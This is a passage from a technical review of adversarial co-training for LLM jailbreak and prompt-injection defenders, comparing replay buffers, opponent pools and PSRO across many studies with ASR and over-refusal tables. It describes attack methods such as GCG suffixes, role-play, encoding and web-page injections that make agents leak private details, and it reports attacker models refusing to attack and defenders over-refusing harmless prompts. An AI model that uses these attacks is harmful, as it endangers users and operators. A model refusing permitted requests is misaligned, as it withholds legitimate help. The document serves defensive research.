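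Sharing weights between the two roles can also lead the attacker to refuse to attack. In Self-RedTeam, the model learns to refuse harmful requests as a defender, and the attacker's instruction to disguise a harmful request is itself a harmful request. Liu and colleagues found that the attacker refused 25.27% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B, 7.21% when they started from a copy of Llama with its refusals removed, and at most 0.11% with the Qwen models. They attribute the problem to Llama's tendency to over-refuse, and note that the Llama defender still improved on most benchmarks.

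Paulus and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a model which can write harmful attacks when given the right instruction is unsafe as a defender, because a user could give it that instruction too. Liu and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest blocking prompts that resemble the attacker's instructions. They argue for using one model for both roles because a model that attacks itself will look for its own weaknesses, while a separate attacker may teach it to resist only that attacker's usual methods.

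Systems with separate attacker and defender models get better results. On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame's defender had an ASR of 8.5% on WildJailbreak, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam's. But AdvGame also used different rewards and a different update, and its runs could use 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours, while Self-RedTeam's took two to four hours on four GPUs. That is roughly 50 to 100 times as much computation if AdvGame used its whole budget. The version of AdvGame with the group-based update is closer to Self-RedTeam in design and had an ASR of 22.3%. It still differs in its reward scheme as well as in using separate models, so nobody can tell from these results how much sharing one model weakens the defender.

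### Has any run shown a true cycle?

No published run of these systems shows the attacker returning to an old strategy, the defender becoming vulnerable to it again and the pair ending up where it started. The closest sign of cycling is the fluctuation in AdvGRPO's and GPT-Red's rewards. Other results suggest that neither was cycling, since AdvGRPO's rewards settled and GPT-Red's attackers and defenders both improved on wider tests. MAGIC's and DACE's cross-play tables don't show a cycle either.

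Strategy collapse and stalling are much better documented. Researchers have reported collapse in both jailbreak and prompt-injection attackers, with fixed defenders and with learning ones. Training has stalled when the defender won too easily and when the attacker refused to attack. Developers have had to work around these failures by preparing the attacker in advance or adding more defenders.

This may partly be because collapse is easier to see. A single sample of attacks from the end of a run is enough to reveal collapse, but researchers have to follow the attacker's strategies through the whole run to detect a cycle. Liu and colleagues classified attacks only from the last ten steps or so. If their attacker had relied on stories at step 50, softened wording at step 100 and stories again at step 150, that sample would not show it.

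The runs may also be too short to show cycling. Lifelong Safety Alignment had only two rounds, while the attacker in the three-attack game needs three moves to return to its first attack. CodeAttack's failure to return by the second round is therefore only weak evidence against cycling. The system's design also makes cycling unlikely, because the defender trains afresh on all the stored attacks and so responds to the attacker's history, as in Brown's fictitious play, and not only to its latest move.

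Collapse can also hide a potential cycle. An attacker that has almost stopped using an old strategy is unlikely to return to it, even if the defender has lost its resistance to that strategy, so the training curves would look stable.

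## Does replaying old attacks prevent forgetting?

When an attacker stops writing an old kind of attack, developers can still train the defender on it by saving past attacks in a replay buffer and mixing some into later training batches. Developers also use replay to preserve a language model's general skills. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes mixing a model's original training data into later fine-tuning. For a jailbreak defender, developers have to decide which attacks to store, which to replay, and when to delete them.

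### R2D2's pool of attack strings

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early system of this kind, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). R2D2 gets its attacks from GCG, a search procedure, instead of an attacker model. GCG uses the defender's weights to find a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, tends to make the defender begin its answer with something like "Sure, here is". GCG is slow, and Mazeika and colleagues note that earlier researchers had trained on a fixed set of attacks instead. R2D2 keeps a pool of attacks throughout training and repeatedly uses GCG to update some of them against the current defender.

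Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) reran R2D2 on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*. They generated one fixed set of GCG attacks and tried it on successive checkpoints. For three of the checkpoints they also generated new attacks against that particular checkpoint. The last column shows how often the model refused the safe prompts in XSTest:

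| Training step | ASR of the fixed attacks | ASR of new attacks | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | About 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 0% | Not tested | 100% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% |

The same attacks failed completely at step 100 but succeeded a quarter of the time at step 500, so R2D2 lost resistance while it was still training on its pool. The early resistance was worth little, though, because at step 50 the model refused every safe prompt in XSTest, and human annotators rated none of its answers to 60 harmless requests as even partly helpful. Its resistance fell as it started answering people again.

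R2D2 still helped somewhat, since the fixed attacks succeeded more often, 57.8% of the time, against a model that had only ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't show how well R2D2 protects against the attacks in its own pool, because the fixed attacks came from a separate run of GCG.

### Safety Self-Play's priority formula

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* describes Safety Self-Play, a system in which one model plays both jailbreak attacker and defender. A judge scores each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance). The defender's reward is 1 for a score of 1 and falls by 0.25 for each additional point. The attacker's reward is 1 minus the defender's.

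The system keeps two stores. If the defender's reward is below 0.5, the attack goes into the defender's store, and the defender will have to answer it again. If the attacker's reward is below 0.5, only the harmful goal goes into the attacker's store, and the attacker will have to write a new attack for it. The items with the highest priority are replayed alongside new attacks. The priority of item *i* is

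$$\text{priority}_i = (1 - \bar{r}_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the reward the item earned most recently, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has replayed it, *N* is the number of items in the store, and *c* is a constant, here $\sqrt{2}$. The first term favours the worst failures. The second is an exploration bonus for items the model has practised least.

In practice, the bonus mostly determines which items the system replays. Each store levelled off at about 80 items, which makes the bonus 2.96 for an item that the system has never replayed, 2.09 after one replay and 0.99 after eight. The first term is always between 0.5 and 1, because items with higher rewards don't enter the store. A mild failure that the system has never replayed therefore scores at least 3.46, while the worst possible failure scores 3.09 after one replay. So the system mostly takes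 the stored items in turn, and severity matters only between items that it has replayed about equally often.

After each replay, the system replaces the item's old reward with the new one and deletes the item if the new reward is at least 0.5. For the defender, a reward of 0.5 corresponds to a judge's score of 3, which counts as a successful attack in the paper's evaluation. The system can therefore delete an attack that still works by that standard.

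*Be Your Own Red Teamer* compares the full system with one that has no replay and one that chooses stored items at random. These are the average ASRs over six published jailbreak methods:

| Model | No defence | No replay | Random replay | Priority formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.4% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral 3 8B | 74.9% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
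| Vicuna-7B | 81.3% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |

Most of the improvement came from self-play without replay. Adding replay with the priority formula cut the remaining attack success rate by 20% to 61%, depending on the model. The formula did better than random choice in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and attack method, and slightly worse in the other four.

These results show that replay makes the defender more robust, but they don't show that it prevents forgetting, because the researchers did not rerun old attacks. Replay also adds training at every step, so the defender with replay may do better than the one without it partly because it was trained more.

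With replay, the rewards of both roles rise during training, which the paper takes to mean that both are improving. The two rewards cannot both rise within one exchange, so the averages must include replayed items, where the attacker and defender work on different cases. Items are stored for replay because their rewards were low, and some of those low scores were bad luck, so their average would probably rise on a retest even if the model had learned nothing.

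### How DACE keeps score of each stored attack

In DACE, Yu and colleagues record how each stored attack has performed. An attack enters the store when it succeeds, with a count of one success (*s* = 1) and no failures (*f* = 0). Each time DACE replays it, the defender writes four answers. If the judge finds any of them unsafe, *s* goes up by 1, and otherwise *f* goes up by 1.

DACE treats the attack's chance of success as unknown and describes it with a Beta distribution, which assigns a likelihood to every possible value between 0 and 1. Before any evidence, all values are equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the distribution is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*), and its mean is the attack's estimated threat:

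$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + s}{2 + s + f}$$

At the start of each round, DACE multiplies both counts by 0.9. The defender has changed since the earlier replays, so old results should count for less. DACE deletes an attack if a replay leaves its estimated threat below 0.45 and its two counts add up to more than 2. This is what happens to an attack that fails in two successive rounds:

| Event | *s* | *f* | Estimated threat | Effective trials (*s* + *f*) | Result |
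|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds and enters the store | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 1 | Kept |
| Decay, then a failed replay | 0.9 | 1 | 0.487 | 1.9 | Kept |
| Decay, then another failed replay | 0.81 | 1.9 | 0.384 | 2.71 | Removed |

DACE chooses attacks for replay by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number from each attack's Beta distribution and replays the 32 attacks with the highest numbers, together with 64 newly written prompts. This favours attacks that are probably dangerous and attacks with few recorded results. For example, an attack with one success and no failures has the same estimated threat, 0.667, as one with seven successes and three failures. But the first attack's distribution is wider, with a standard deviation of 0.24 compared with 0.13, so it produces very high numbers more often.

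DACE replays few of its stored attacks more than once or twice. A run has 150 defender steps with 32 replays each, or 4,800 in total, and the store holds up to 4,000 attacks. Many stored attacks are probably never replayed. Yet old attacks worked far less often against DACE's final defender than against the one trained without replay. Much of the protection must therefore carry over from replayed attacks to similar ones that were not replayed.

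Yu and colleagues also report that the average estimated threat in the store stays at roughly 0.6 to 0.7, which they take as evidence that DACE keeps finding attacks that are still dangerous. This is weak evidence that the attacks still work, because a store full of untested attacks would have nearly the same average. An attack that DACE never replays starts at 0.667 and is still at 0.58 after nine rounds of decay.

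### Separating replay from variety

DACE also rewards its attacker for using varied strategies, so one might wonder which of the two components does the work. Yu and colleagues trained defenders with each component, with both and with neither. In all four runs, the attacker had to name a risk category and an attack style for each attack. These are the resulting ASRs on WildJailbreak:

| | No reward for variety | Reward for variety |
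|---|---|---|
| No replay | 19.3% | 16.0% |
| Replay | 15.0% | 6.8% |

Replay lowered the ASR by 4.3 points when the attacker had no reward for variety and by 9.2 points when it did. A likely reason for the difference is that a varied attacker fills the store with a wider range of attacks. When Yu and colleagues added replay to MAGIC without requiring the attacker to name its strategy, the ASR fell only from 19.8% to 17.8%. MAGIC's ASR has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points between training runs, so a 2-point drop could easily be due to chance. Each figure in the table also comes from a single run, but ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain a drop as large as 9.2 points.

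WildJailbreak measures general robustness, so the table doesn't measure forgetting either. The earlier test with stored attacks is better evidence because it isolates replay. Removing replay more than tripled the success rate of the oldest attacks, while removing the variety reward made little difference.

### What replay cannot do

A stored text stays the same while the defender changes. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, the fixed attacks succeeded only 3.5% of the time at step 250, while new attacks against the same checkpoint succeeded 41.5% of the time. A defender that trains on stored texts may learn to recognise them but remain vulnerable to small variations. To try to avoid this, systems with replay also train on new attacks, which make up two thirds of each defender batch in DACE. R2D2 updates the stored attacks themselves, but GCG could still find new ones that worked. Developers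 can instead store old attackers and have them write new attacks for the current defender.

A replay buffer can hold only attacks that the attacker has found. If the attacker never tries a cipher, replay cannot protect the defender against ciphers. DACE's reward for variety reduces this problem within its 120 combinations of risk category and attack style. An attack that fits none of these combinations still enters the buffer if it works, but the attacker gets no extra reward for finding it.

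Replay adds a moderate amount of computation. DACE's defender answers 96 prompts per step instead of 64. Yu and colleagues put the increase in generated answers at 50% for the defender's turn and 25% for a whole round. Storing a few thousand texts takes almost no space.

Replay could also make a defender refuse too much. If half of the new prompts are harmful and all of the replayed ones are, harmful prompts make up two thirds of a DACE batch. In DACE, however, the defender trained with replay refused less:

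| DACE run | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Without replay | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| With replay | 99.4% | 94.0% |

This is again one run of each kind, but it is evidence that replay doesn't necessarily cause over-refusal. DACE penalises refusals of harmless requests, which probably helps. Safety Self-Play trains only on harmful goals, and its Qwen2.5-7B defender refused 25.3% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, another test set for over-refusal. Four other defences refused between 29.6% and 36.2% of them. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* gives no figure for the model before training or for the version without replay, so we can't tell whether replay contributed to Safety Self-Play's refusals.

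### When deleting an attack causes a relapse

Deleting an attack from the replay store can cause the defender to forget how to resist it, because the defender then trains against it only if the attacker generates something similar again.

DACE can delete an attack after two failed replays, which means eight safe answers in a row. Suppose the attack still works 10% of the time and each answer is independent. The chance of eight safe answers is $0.9^8$, or 43%. For an attack that works 20% of the time, it is 17%. So DACE will sometimes discard attacks that the defender has not fully learned to block, and a store of thousands of attacks gives it many opportunities to do so. (Yu and colleagues say in one passage that deletion takes at least three failed replays, but their formula and the worked example above allow it after two.)

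Yu and colleagues reply that one lucky refusal is never enough to delete an attack. They also point out that DACE deletes only a single text, and the attacker still gets a reward for exploring the same combination of style and topic. This helps if the attacker then writes attacks similar to the deleted one, but the run without replay suggests that covering the same combination does not guarantee that.

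Safety Self-Play takes a greater risk by deleting an attack after one good enough retest. Some of the early failures missing from its store may have been deleted after a lucky answer. Developers could guard against this with little extra computation by keeping deleted attacks in a separate archive and occasionally testing the defender on a sample of them.

### Do old attacks help against new ones?

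Replay would be much more valuable if it also protected a defender against new attacks. We could expect this if, as *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (ICLR 2026) proposes, new jailbreaks largely recombine skills from earlier ones, such as inventing a fictional setting or hiding a request in code.

The paper tests this idea on 32 papers about jailbreak attacks, published over two years. It uses language models to extract the skills in each attack and condenses them into a smaller dictionary of basic skills. Later attacks can be described as combinations of a few earlier skills, and the descriptions get better as the dictionary covers more skills. The paper also finds that training models on many different combinations of skills, instead of on individual attacks, makes them more robust to attacks they have not seen.

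However, a defender that blocks every skill separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. Suppose a defender gives a harmful request a danger score of 2.2 and refuses anything above 1.5. If role-play and translation into French each lower the score by 0.5, the defender refuses the request when the attacker uses only one of them, because the score is still 1.7. It answers when the attacker uses both, because the score drops to 1.2. MAGIC's attacker has already combined these two skills.

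A buffer that stores only finished attacks trains the defender on combinations the attacker has already used. DACE's ten styles can form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, but its attacker is told to choose just one style per attack. If the recombination hypothesis is right, storing the skills and continuing to combine them in new ways may work better than replaying the same texts.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that old ideas can also make an attacker more effective. They used GPT-4o to extract the main insights from many research papers on jailbreaking, and prepared their attacker with these before training it against a defender. After the first round, the attacker succeeded 73% of the time against RR, a model other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. Using attacks it had developed against RR, it also succeeded 57% of the time against LAT, another hardened model. This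 fits the recombination hypothesis, but the attacker also learned from its own successes during training, so we don't know how much of its skill came from the papers.

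## Does training against a pool of opponents help?

An opponent pool stores past attacker models, whereas a replay buffer stores only the texts of their attacks. The defender trains against models drawn from the pool, and each one writes a new attack for every request. If a stored attacker favours role-play, the defender keeps seeing role-play in new wordings, so it cannot rely on recognising particular texts.

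A stored attacker's weights are frozen, so failed attacks don't update it. It can still adapt to the current defender during an attempt if it receives that defender's responses. If it receives only the request or the web page, it will keep producing the kinds of attack that worked on the defenders it trained against.

Some pools hold past checkpoints from a single run, mainly to prevent forgetting by keeping old strategies in the defender's training. Other pools hold several different models that train at the same time, mainly to counter strategy collapse, because a single trick is less likely to work on all of them. Either kind can hold defenders as well as attackers.

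In the three-attack game, a defender that met only one kind of attack switched from the broad defence to a narrow one. A pool can prevent this, although it cannot create a broad defence where none exists. Suppose the newest attacker uses only encoding, and the pool also holds an older attacker that uses only role-play. If the defender meets each half the time, guarding only against encoding gives an ASR of 32.5%, while the broad defence gives 10%.

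### From the hall of fame to the StarCraft league

Cliff and Miller saved the champions of past generations to measure progress. In 1997 Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew used such champions for training instead. Their "hall of fame" keeps the best individual of every generation, and new individuals play against a sample of these champions as well as current opponents.

In 2017 Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which also works out how much each stored opponent should count. Applied to jailbreaks, the loop is:

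1. Start with one attacker and one defender.
2. Run every stored attacker against every stored defender and record the ASRs in a cross-play table.
3. Treat the table as a small game and compute its equilibrium, which gives the proportions in which each side should use its models.
4. Train a new attacker against defenders drawn in those proportions, and a new defender against attackers drawn in theirs.
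5. Add both to the pool and go back to step 2.

Fictitious play, by contrast, responds to the plain average of everything the opponent has done. This is how PSRO would run in the three-attack game with a broad defence available:

| Round | Attacks in the pool | Defences in the pool | ASR at the pool's equilibrium | What training adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role-play | Role-play guard | 5% | Encoding attack |
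| 2 | Role-play, encoding | Role-play guard | 60% | Encoding guard |
| 3 | Role-play, encoding | Both guards | 32.5% | Foreign-language attack, broad defence |
| 4 | All three | Both guards, broad defence | 10% | Nothing that changes the ASR |

The defender finds the broad defence in round 3, when it first faces two attacks at once. After that it has no incentive to return to a narrow one, because the older attacks stay in the pool.

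DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a "league" of current and past players. The main players faced opponents that beat them more often than opponents they beat easily. The league also included exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in other players rather than to play well in general. A jailbreak attacker that trains only against the newest defender is similar to these exploiters.

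*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies PSRO to red-teaming. The attacker tries to draw toxic replies from a chatbot over several turns, and both models have 3 billion parameters. Ma, Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid the narrow range of attacks produced by training against a fixed defender. In their example of an attacker trained that way, 54.7% of the attacks were about stealing and 23.1% about killing. Their system follows the loop above and adds a bonus for new models whose conversations differ in meaning from those of models already in the pool.

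Ma and colleagues prove that the method approaches an equilibrium, but the proof requires a zero-sum game, a diversity bonus that fades to zero, and new models that come close to the best possible response. Reinforcement learning on a language model does not guarantee the last condition. As in fictitious play, the result applies to a mixture of models, not to any single one.

They also report that their game has the spinning-top shape that Czarnecki and colleagues found in board games, with most of the cycling at intermediate skill levels. Their evidence is how the spread of payoffs changes during training, which is only indirect because payoffs can also spread out when some models are simply stronger than others.

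### Web agents that face earlier attackers

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARLAS, a system for indirect prompt injection. The defender is an agent that does tasks on web pages and knows invented private details, such as a password. At each step, the attacker inserts text at a random point in the page. The attacker wins if the agent includes any of those details in an action on the page.

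Wang and colleagues train the defending agent against attackers drawn uniformly at random from all checkpoints so far, but train the attacker only against the newest agent. They want to prevent the defender from cycling without rewarding the attacker for tricks that work only on outdated agents.

They ran every stage of the attacker against every stage of the agent on new tasks. Both sides started from Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and first learned from examples by a larger model (the "warm-up"). The ASRs were:

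| Attacker | Untrained agent | Agent after warm-up | Iteration 5 | Iteration 10 | Iteration 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2% | 6% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| After warm-up | 16% | 22% | 16% | 13% | 11% |
| Iteration 5 | 29% | 30% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| Iteration 10 | 44% | 45% | 41% | 31% | 25% |
| Iteration 15 | 55% | 53% | 45% | 42% | 37% |

From the warm-up onwards, no attacker did better against a later agent than against an earlier one, so at this level of detail there is no sign that the agent relapsed. The matched ASR still rose from 22% after the warm-up to 37% at the end because the attacker improved faster than the agent.

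Wang and colleagues also trained a version without the pool, in which the newest agent always faced the newest attacker. Against four attackers, the average ASR was 15% without the pool and 12% with it. Against the strongest, which came from the full system, ASR was 41% without the pool and 34% with it.

The difference between the two runs' attackers was much larger. Against the untrained agent, the attacker from the run with the pool succeeded 55% of the time, and the one from the run without it only 11%. An attacker succeeded 16% of the time after the warm-up alone, so the attacker without a pool probably got weaker during training, as MAGIC's did. The matched ASRs, 10% without the pool and 34% with it, therefore rank the two agents in the wrong order.

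The pool changed only the agent's opponents, so it is surprising that it helped the attacker so much. One possible explanation is that the attacker stalls without the pool. An agent that concentrates on the newest attacker may block nearly all of that attacker's attempts, leaving it too few successes to learn from.

### Keeping past versions of both sides

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps past defenders as well as past attackers. It also covers indirect prompt injection, in tasks such as shopping, banking and travel booking. The attacker can inject text several times during one task and sees the agent's visible actions in between, so even a stored attacker can adapt to the current defender. The attacker and defender both start from Qwen3.5-9B.

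Whenever a task includes an attack, the system chooses the opponents as follows:

| Share of tasks | Attacker | Defender | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Current | Current | Both |
| 25% | Past | Current | Defender |
| 25% | Current | Past | Attacker |
| 10% | Fixed templates | Current | Defender |

Each side has four places for past checkpoints. A new candidate holds one on probation until it has played at least 32 times in each of seven groups of tasks. After that, its chance of keeping a place depends on a weight, which is its average reward minus the lowest average among the candidates, plus 0.01. With averages of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, the weights are 0.11, 0.06 and 0.01, so the strongest candidate has a 61% chance of getting the first place filled and the weakest has a 6% chance.

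This rule keeps the defender from training against weak attackers, but it carries the same risk of forgetting as deleting attacks from a replay buffer, because the rule may drop an old attacker once the defender has learned to block it. ARLAS avoids this by sampling all past attackers equally.

Zhang and colleagues trained one run for each combination of past opponents. Safe completion means that the agent finished the user's task and the attack failed. The last column shows how often each run's attacker succeeded against the untrained model, counting only tasks in which it got a chance to inject text:

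| Past opponents in training | Safe completion | ASR | Attacker's success against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.73% | 28.48% | 57.40% |
| Past attackers only | 52.15% | 27.97% | 58.20% |
| Past defenders only | 52.65% | 27.55% | 63.10% |
| Both | 54.09% | 26.37% | 65.65% |

Training with past attackers alone, the arrangement closest to ARLAS, added only five safe completions in 1,187 cases. Using both kinds of past opponent added 28. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three random seeds, the ASR averaged 25.78% with both kinds and 28.14% with neither. Chance in the evaluation is therefore an unlikely explanation for that gap, but they tested the same two trained defenders each time, and a second training run could easily change differences this small.

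Training against a pool of past opponents helped the attackers more than the defenders. It raised the attacker's success against the untrained model by nearly 6 points, or by about 8 when the defender also trained against past attackers. An attacker trained against several defenders probably has to learn methods that work on more than one of them.

Fine-tuning the defender after co-training helped much more. Zhang and colleagues ran the stored attackers against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as those models worked through the training tasks. They kept examples in which the stronger model resisted the attack and finished the task, and added some successful runs in which no injection appeared. Fine-tuning the co-trained defender on the resulting 5,760 examples cut its ASR from 25.78% to 0.22% and raised safe completion from 54.84% to 76.24%.

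They also tested how much of this came from the co-trained starting point and how much from the stored attackers. All four defenders in the next table learned from the same two teachers and the same number of examples:

| Starting model | Teachers faced fixed attacks | Teachers faced stored attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.00% | 5.98% |
| Co-trained | 9.01% | 0.25% |

Before training, the model's ASR was about 41%. Copying the teachers' behaviour under fixed attacks lowered it to 15%, a better result than co-training with past opponents achieved alone. Much of the gain therefore came from imitating models that already resisted these attacks well (on the same test, GLM-5.2 had an ASR of 0.42% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 5.05%). But using the stored attackers also made the examples much more useful, and starting from the co-trained model helped with either set of examples.

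Past opponents improved co-training modestly, and the stored attackers were more useful after co-training, as a source of attacks for the teachers to resist. Zhang and colleagues compared the stored attackers with fixed attacks, not with the final attacker alone, so this does not show that several stored attackers are better than one. The test attacker also came from the same co-training run, which gives an advantage to defenders that learned from other attackers in that run.

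### Several different opponents at once

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many defenders partly to prevent strategy collapse. The three-attack game shows why this might help. Suppose three defenders each guard against a different attack. An attacker that always uses role-play succeeds 41.7% of the time on average. If it first tests the defender to find out which attack is guarded, then uses another, it succeeds 60% of the time. Varying the attack helps here only because the attacker can find out which defender it is facing, as GPT-Red can by testing drafts.

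In an early GPT-Red run, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against nine frozen defenders. They then tried the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which they took as a sign that the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses particular to each defender. This is probably right, but some of the failures may be due to chance, because an attack selected for working once may fail on a second try even against its original target. For the final run, they used a suite of OpenAI's past models, up to GPT-5.5, as defenders.

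In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) train four attackers against four defenders, mainly on code security. The attackers hide a known type of weakness in changes to real applications, the defenders review the changes, and a program runs an exploit to check that the weakness is real. They also use this method for jailbreaks, where the attackers rewrite harmful requests and the defenders guard another model.

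While one side trains, the other side's four models stay frozen and act as a committee. In the code version, an attacker's reward depends on the committee's average performance, so an attack that works on only one model earns little. This favours attacks that work on all four models, whereas GPT-Red faces one chosen defender at a time and can tailor its attack to that defender.

The system also uses the pool to decide which outputs to reinforce. Two models on the same side get the same task and the same opponents, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the other's. If two attackers earn 0.2 and 0.1 on a hard task, their advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. If the baseline were a general average of 0.5, both advantages would be negative, even though one attack was better.

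Every 50 rounds, the system removes the model with the lowest score, which combines the model's results with how much its strategies differ from those of the other models. It replaces that model with either a slightly altered copy of a remaining model or a blend of two.

These are the results for the jailbreak guards, with a judge that had not supplied the training rewards:

| Guard | ASR on WildGuardTest | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
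|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| One attacker and one defender | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Four of each, compared with the general average | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Four of each, compared with each other | 4.6% | 3.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the reduction in ASR, and co-training a single pair lowered it by just one more point. Co-training a population cut the remaining ASR from 8.2% to 5.9%, and comparing peers on the same task brought it down to 4.6%. The guards refused almost the same share of safe prompts in all three co-trained versions, so extra refusals do not explain the gain.

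In code security, the population by itself contributed less. On applications that the defenders had not seen, a single pair reached 61.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A population whose members were compared with the general average reached 62.5%, and one whose members were compared with each other reached 64.8%. Training against frozen attackers gave 60.8%. Pahwa and colleagues tested a single defender from the population at the end, so these gains do not come from four models voting.

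A population can also become uniform. When Pahwa and colleagues stopped replacing weak models and stopped rewarding differences, the attackers' strategies covered 3.2 of six ways of hiding a weakness, compared with 5.4 in the full system, and the defenders' accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

### What evolving programs can add

The jailbreak and injection studies provide little evidence on whether a pool reduces cycling, because their published records show no clear cycle to reduce. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied Core War, a 1984 programming game in which cycles are common. Two or more small programs share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to crash the others and be the last one running.

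A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and alters the programs. In each round, the system evolves a new program to beat the winners of earlier rounds, then stores it unchanged. Kumar and colleagues varied how many past winners the new program had to face. They counted a cycle whenever program A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Raising the number of past winners from one to ten cut cycles by 77%.

Part of this reduction is by construction, because no cycle could exist among the programs if each new one beat all its predecessors one-on-one. But the result also shows that evolution could find programs that beat many different predecessors at once, which would have been impossible if the game were as purely cyclic as rock-paper-scissors.

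Kumar and colleagues also ran the evolved programs against 317 programs written by people, which had played no part in the evolution. The evolved programs beat or tied a growing share of these over the rounds, whether they had trained against one past winner or ten. This improvement occurred even in the runs with many cycles, so a developer who sees some cycling should not assume that a defender has stopped improving.

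Training against a single fixed opponent did not produce the same breadth. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, these specialists could beat or tie 96.3% of the human-written programs, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%.

Core War is a limited guide to jailbreaking. Every program both attacks and defends, and the simulator determines the winner without the errors of a language-model judge. The programs have no harmless requests to answer, so they cannot win through some equivalent of refusing everything. Each round also produces a new program, while co-training keeps changing the same defender's weights, which is how the defender forgets. The experiment is good evidence that training against past opponents can suppress cycles, but not that it will keep a language model from losing old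 defences. Training against past champions can also backfire, as it sometimes did for Nolfi and Floreano's robots.

### What a pool costs and what it misses

Replay stores a few thousand short texts, but a pool has to store and run whole models. A copy of a model with 9 billion parameters takes about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. CoER used 56 GPUs for co-training, 16 of them just to run past opponents. Pahwa and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by keeping one shared model and giving each member of the population a small set of added weights, about 0.1% of the model's size. Their runs fit on four GPUs.

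PSRO also requires filling in a cross-play table. Going from ten models per side to eleven means testing 21 new pairs, each on enough requests to estimate ASR reliably.

Practice against old opponents also takes time away from new ones. If training picks attackers from the pool with equal probability, the newest one gets half of the matches in a pool of two but less than 7% in a pool of 15. The defender then learns slowly from the attacks it currently handles worst. CoER limits this by reserving 40% of its attacked tasks for the current attacker and defender.

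Like a replay buffer, a pool cannot prepare the defender for attacks that none of its attackers tries, and adding more models with the same gap does not help. Pool members often have much in common. CoER's attackers and defenders all started from the same model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of attackers might expose weaknesses that theirs miss. The four attackers in *Peer Pressure* also share a base model, as well as a judge. If the judge wrongly scores some harmful answers as safe, no attacker in the pool is rewarded for eliciting them.

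Developers could add attackers built on other companies' models, search programs such as GCG, or attacks written by people. CoER's fixed templates add a little of this variety. But none of these experiments compares a pool from one model family with an equally large pool from several, so nobody knows how much of the shared weakness a more varied pool would remove.

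## Does the robustness hold against attackers the defender has never met?

A pool of attackers prepares a defender only for the kinds of attack its members try. To find out what the pool missed, researchers can test the defender with attack methods from outside the run, or freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it. These are the two hardest tests on the ladder described earlier, and researchers have run the second on few co-trained defenders.

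### Jailbreak methods from outside the run

Yu and colleagues tried five published jailbreak methods on their finished DACE defender. One was GCG, the search for character strings that R2D2 also uses. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model revises the prompt after seeing each answer, and TAP follows several lines of revision at once. AutoDAN breeds prompts by altering and recombining the most successful ones, and AutoDAN-Turbo is the search program with a library of strategies. None of the five took part in training. GPT-4o judged the answers to 320 HarmBench requests, and the ASRs for Qwen2.5-7B were:

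| Attack method | Before co-training | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.90% | 22.50% | 11.25% | 10.31% |
| PAIR | 44.38% | 31.88% | 25.31% | 17.81% |
| TAP | 63.75% | 40.00% | 35.63% | 33.43% |
| AutoDAN | 47.81% | 30.31% | 24.38% | 22.18% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.00% | 66.88% | 54.69% | 42.81% |

The figures for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC come from the MAGIC team, whose test procedure Yu and colleagues followed.

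Co-training helped against every method, even GCG, whose character strings look nothing like the readable rewrites used in training, so the defenders learned more than how to resist the attackers they trained with. But DACE's training cut GCG's success by 77% and AutoDAN-Turbo's by only 43%. AutoDAN-Turbo still worked on 137 of the 320 requests (42.8%), while DACE's matched ASR was never above 3.44%, though part of that gap comes from the change of judge. The most successful of the five methods had lower rates on the other two models that Yu and colleagues trained, reaching 25.6% on Qwen2.5-14B and 22.8% on Llama-3.1-8B.

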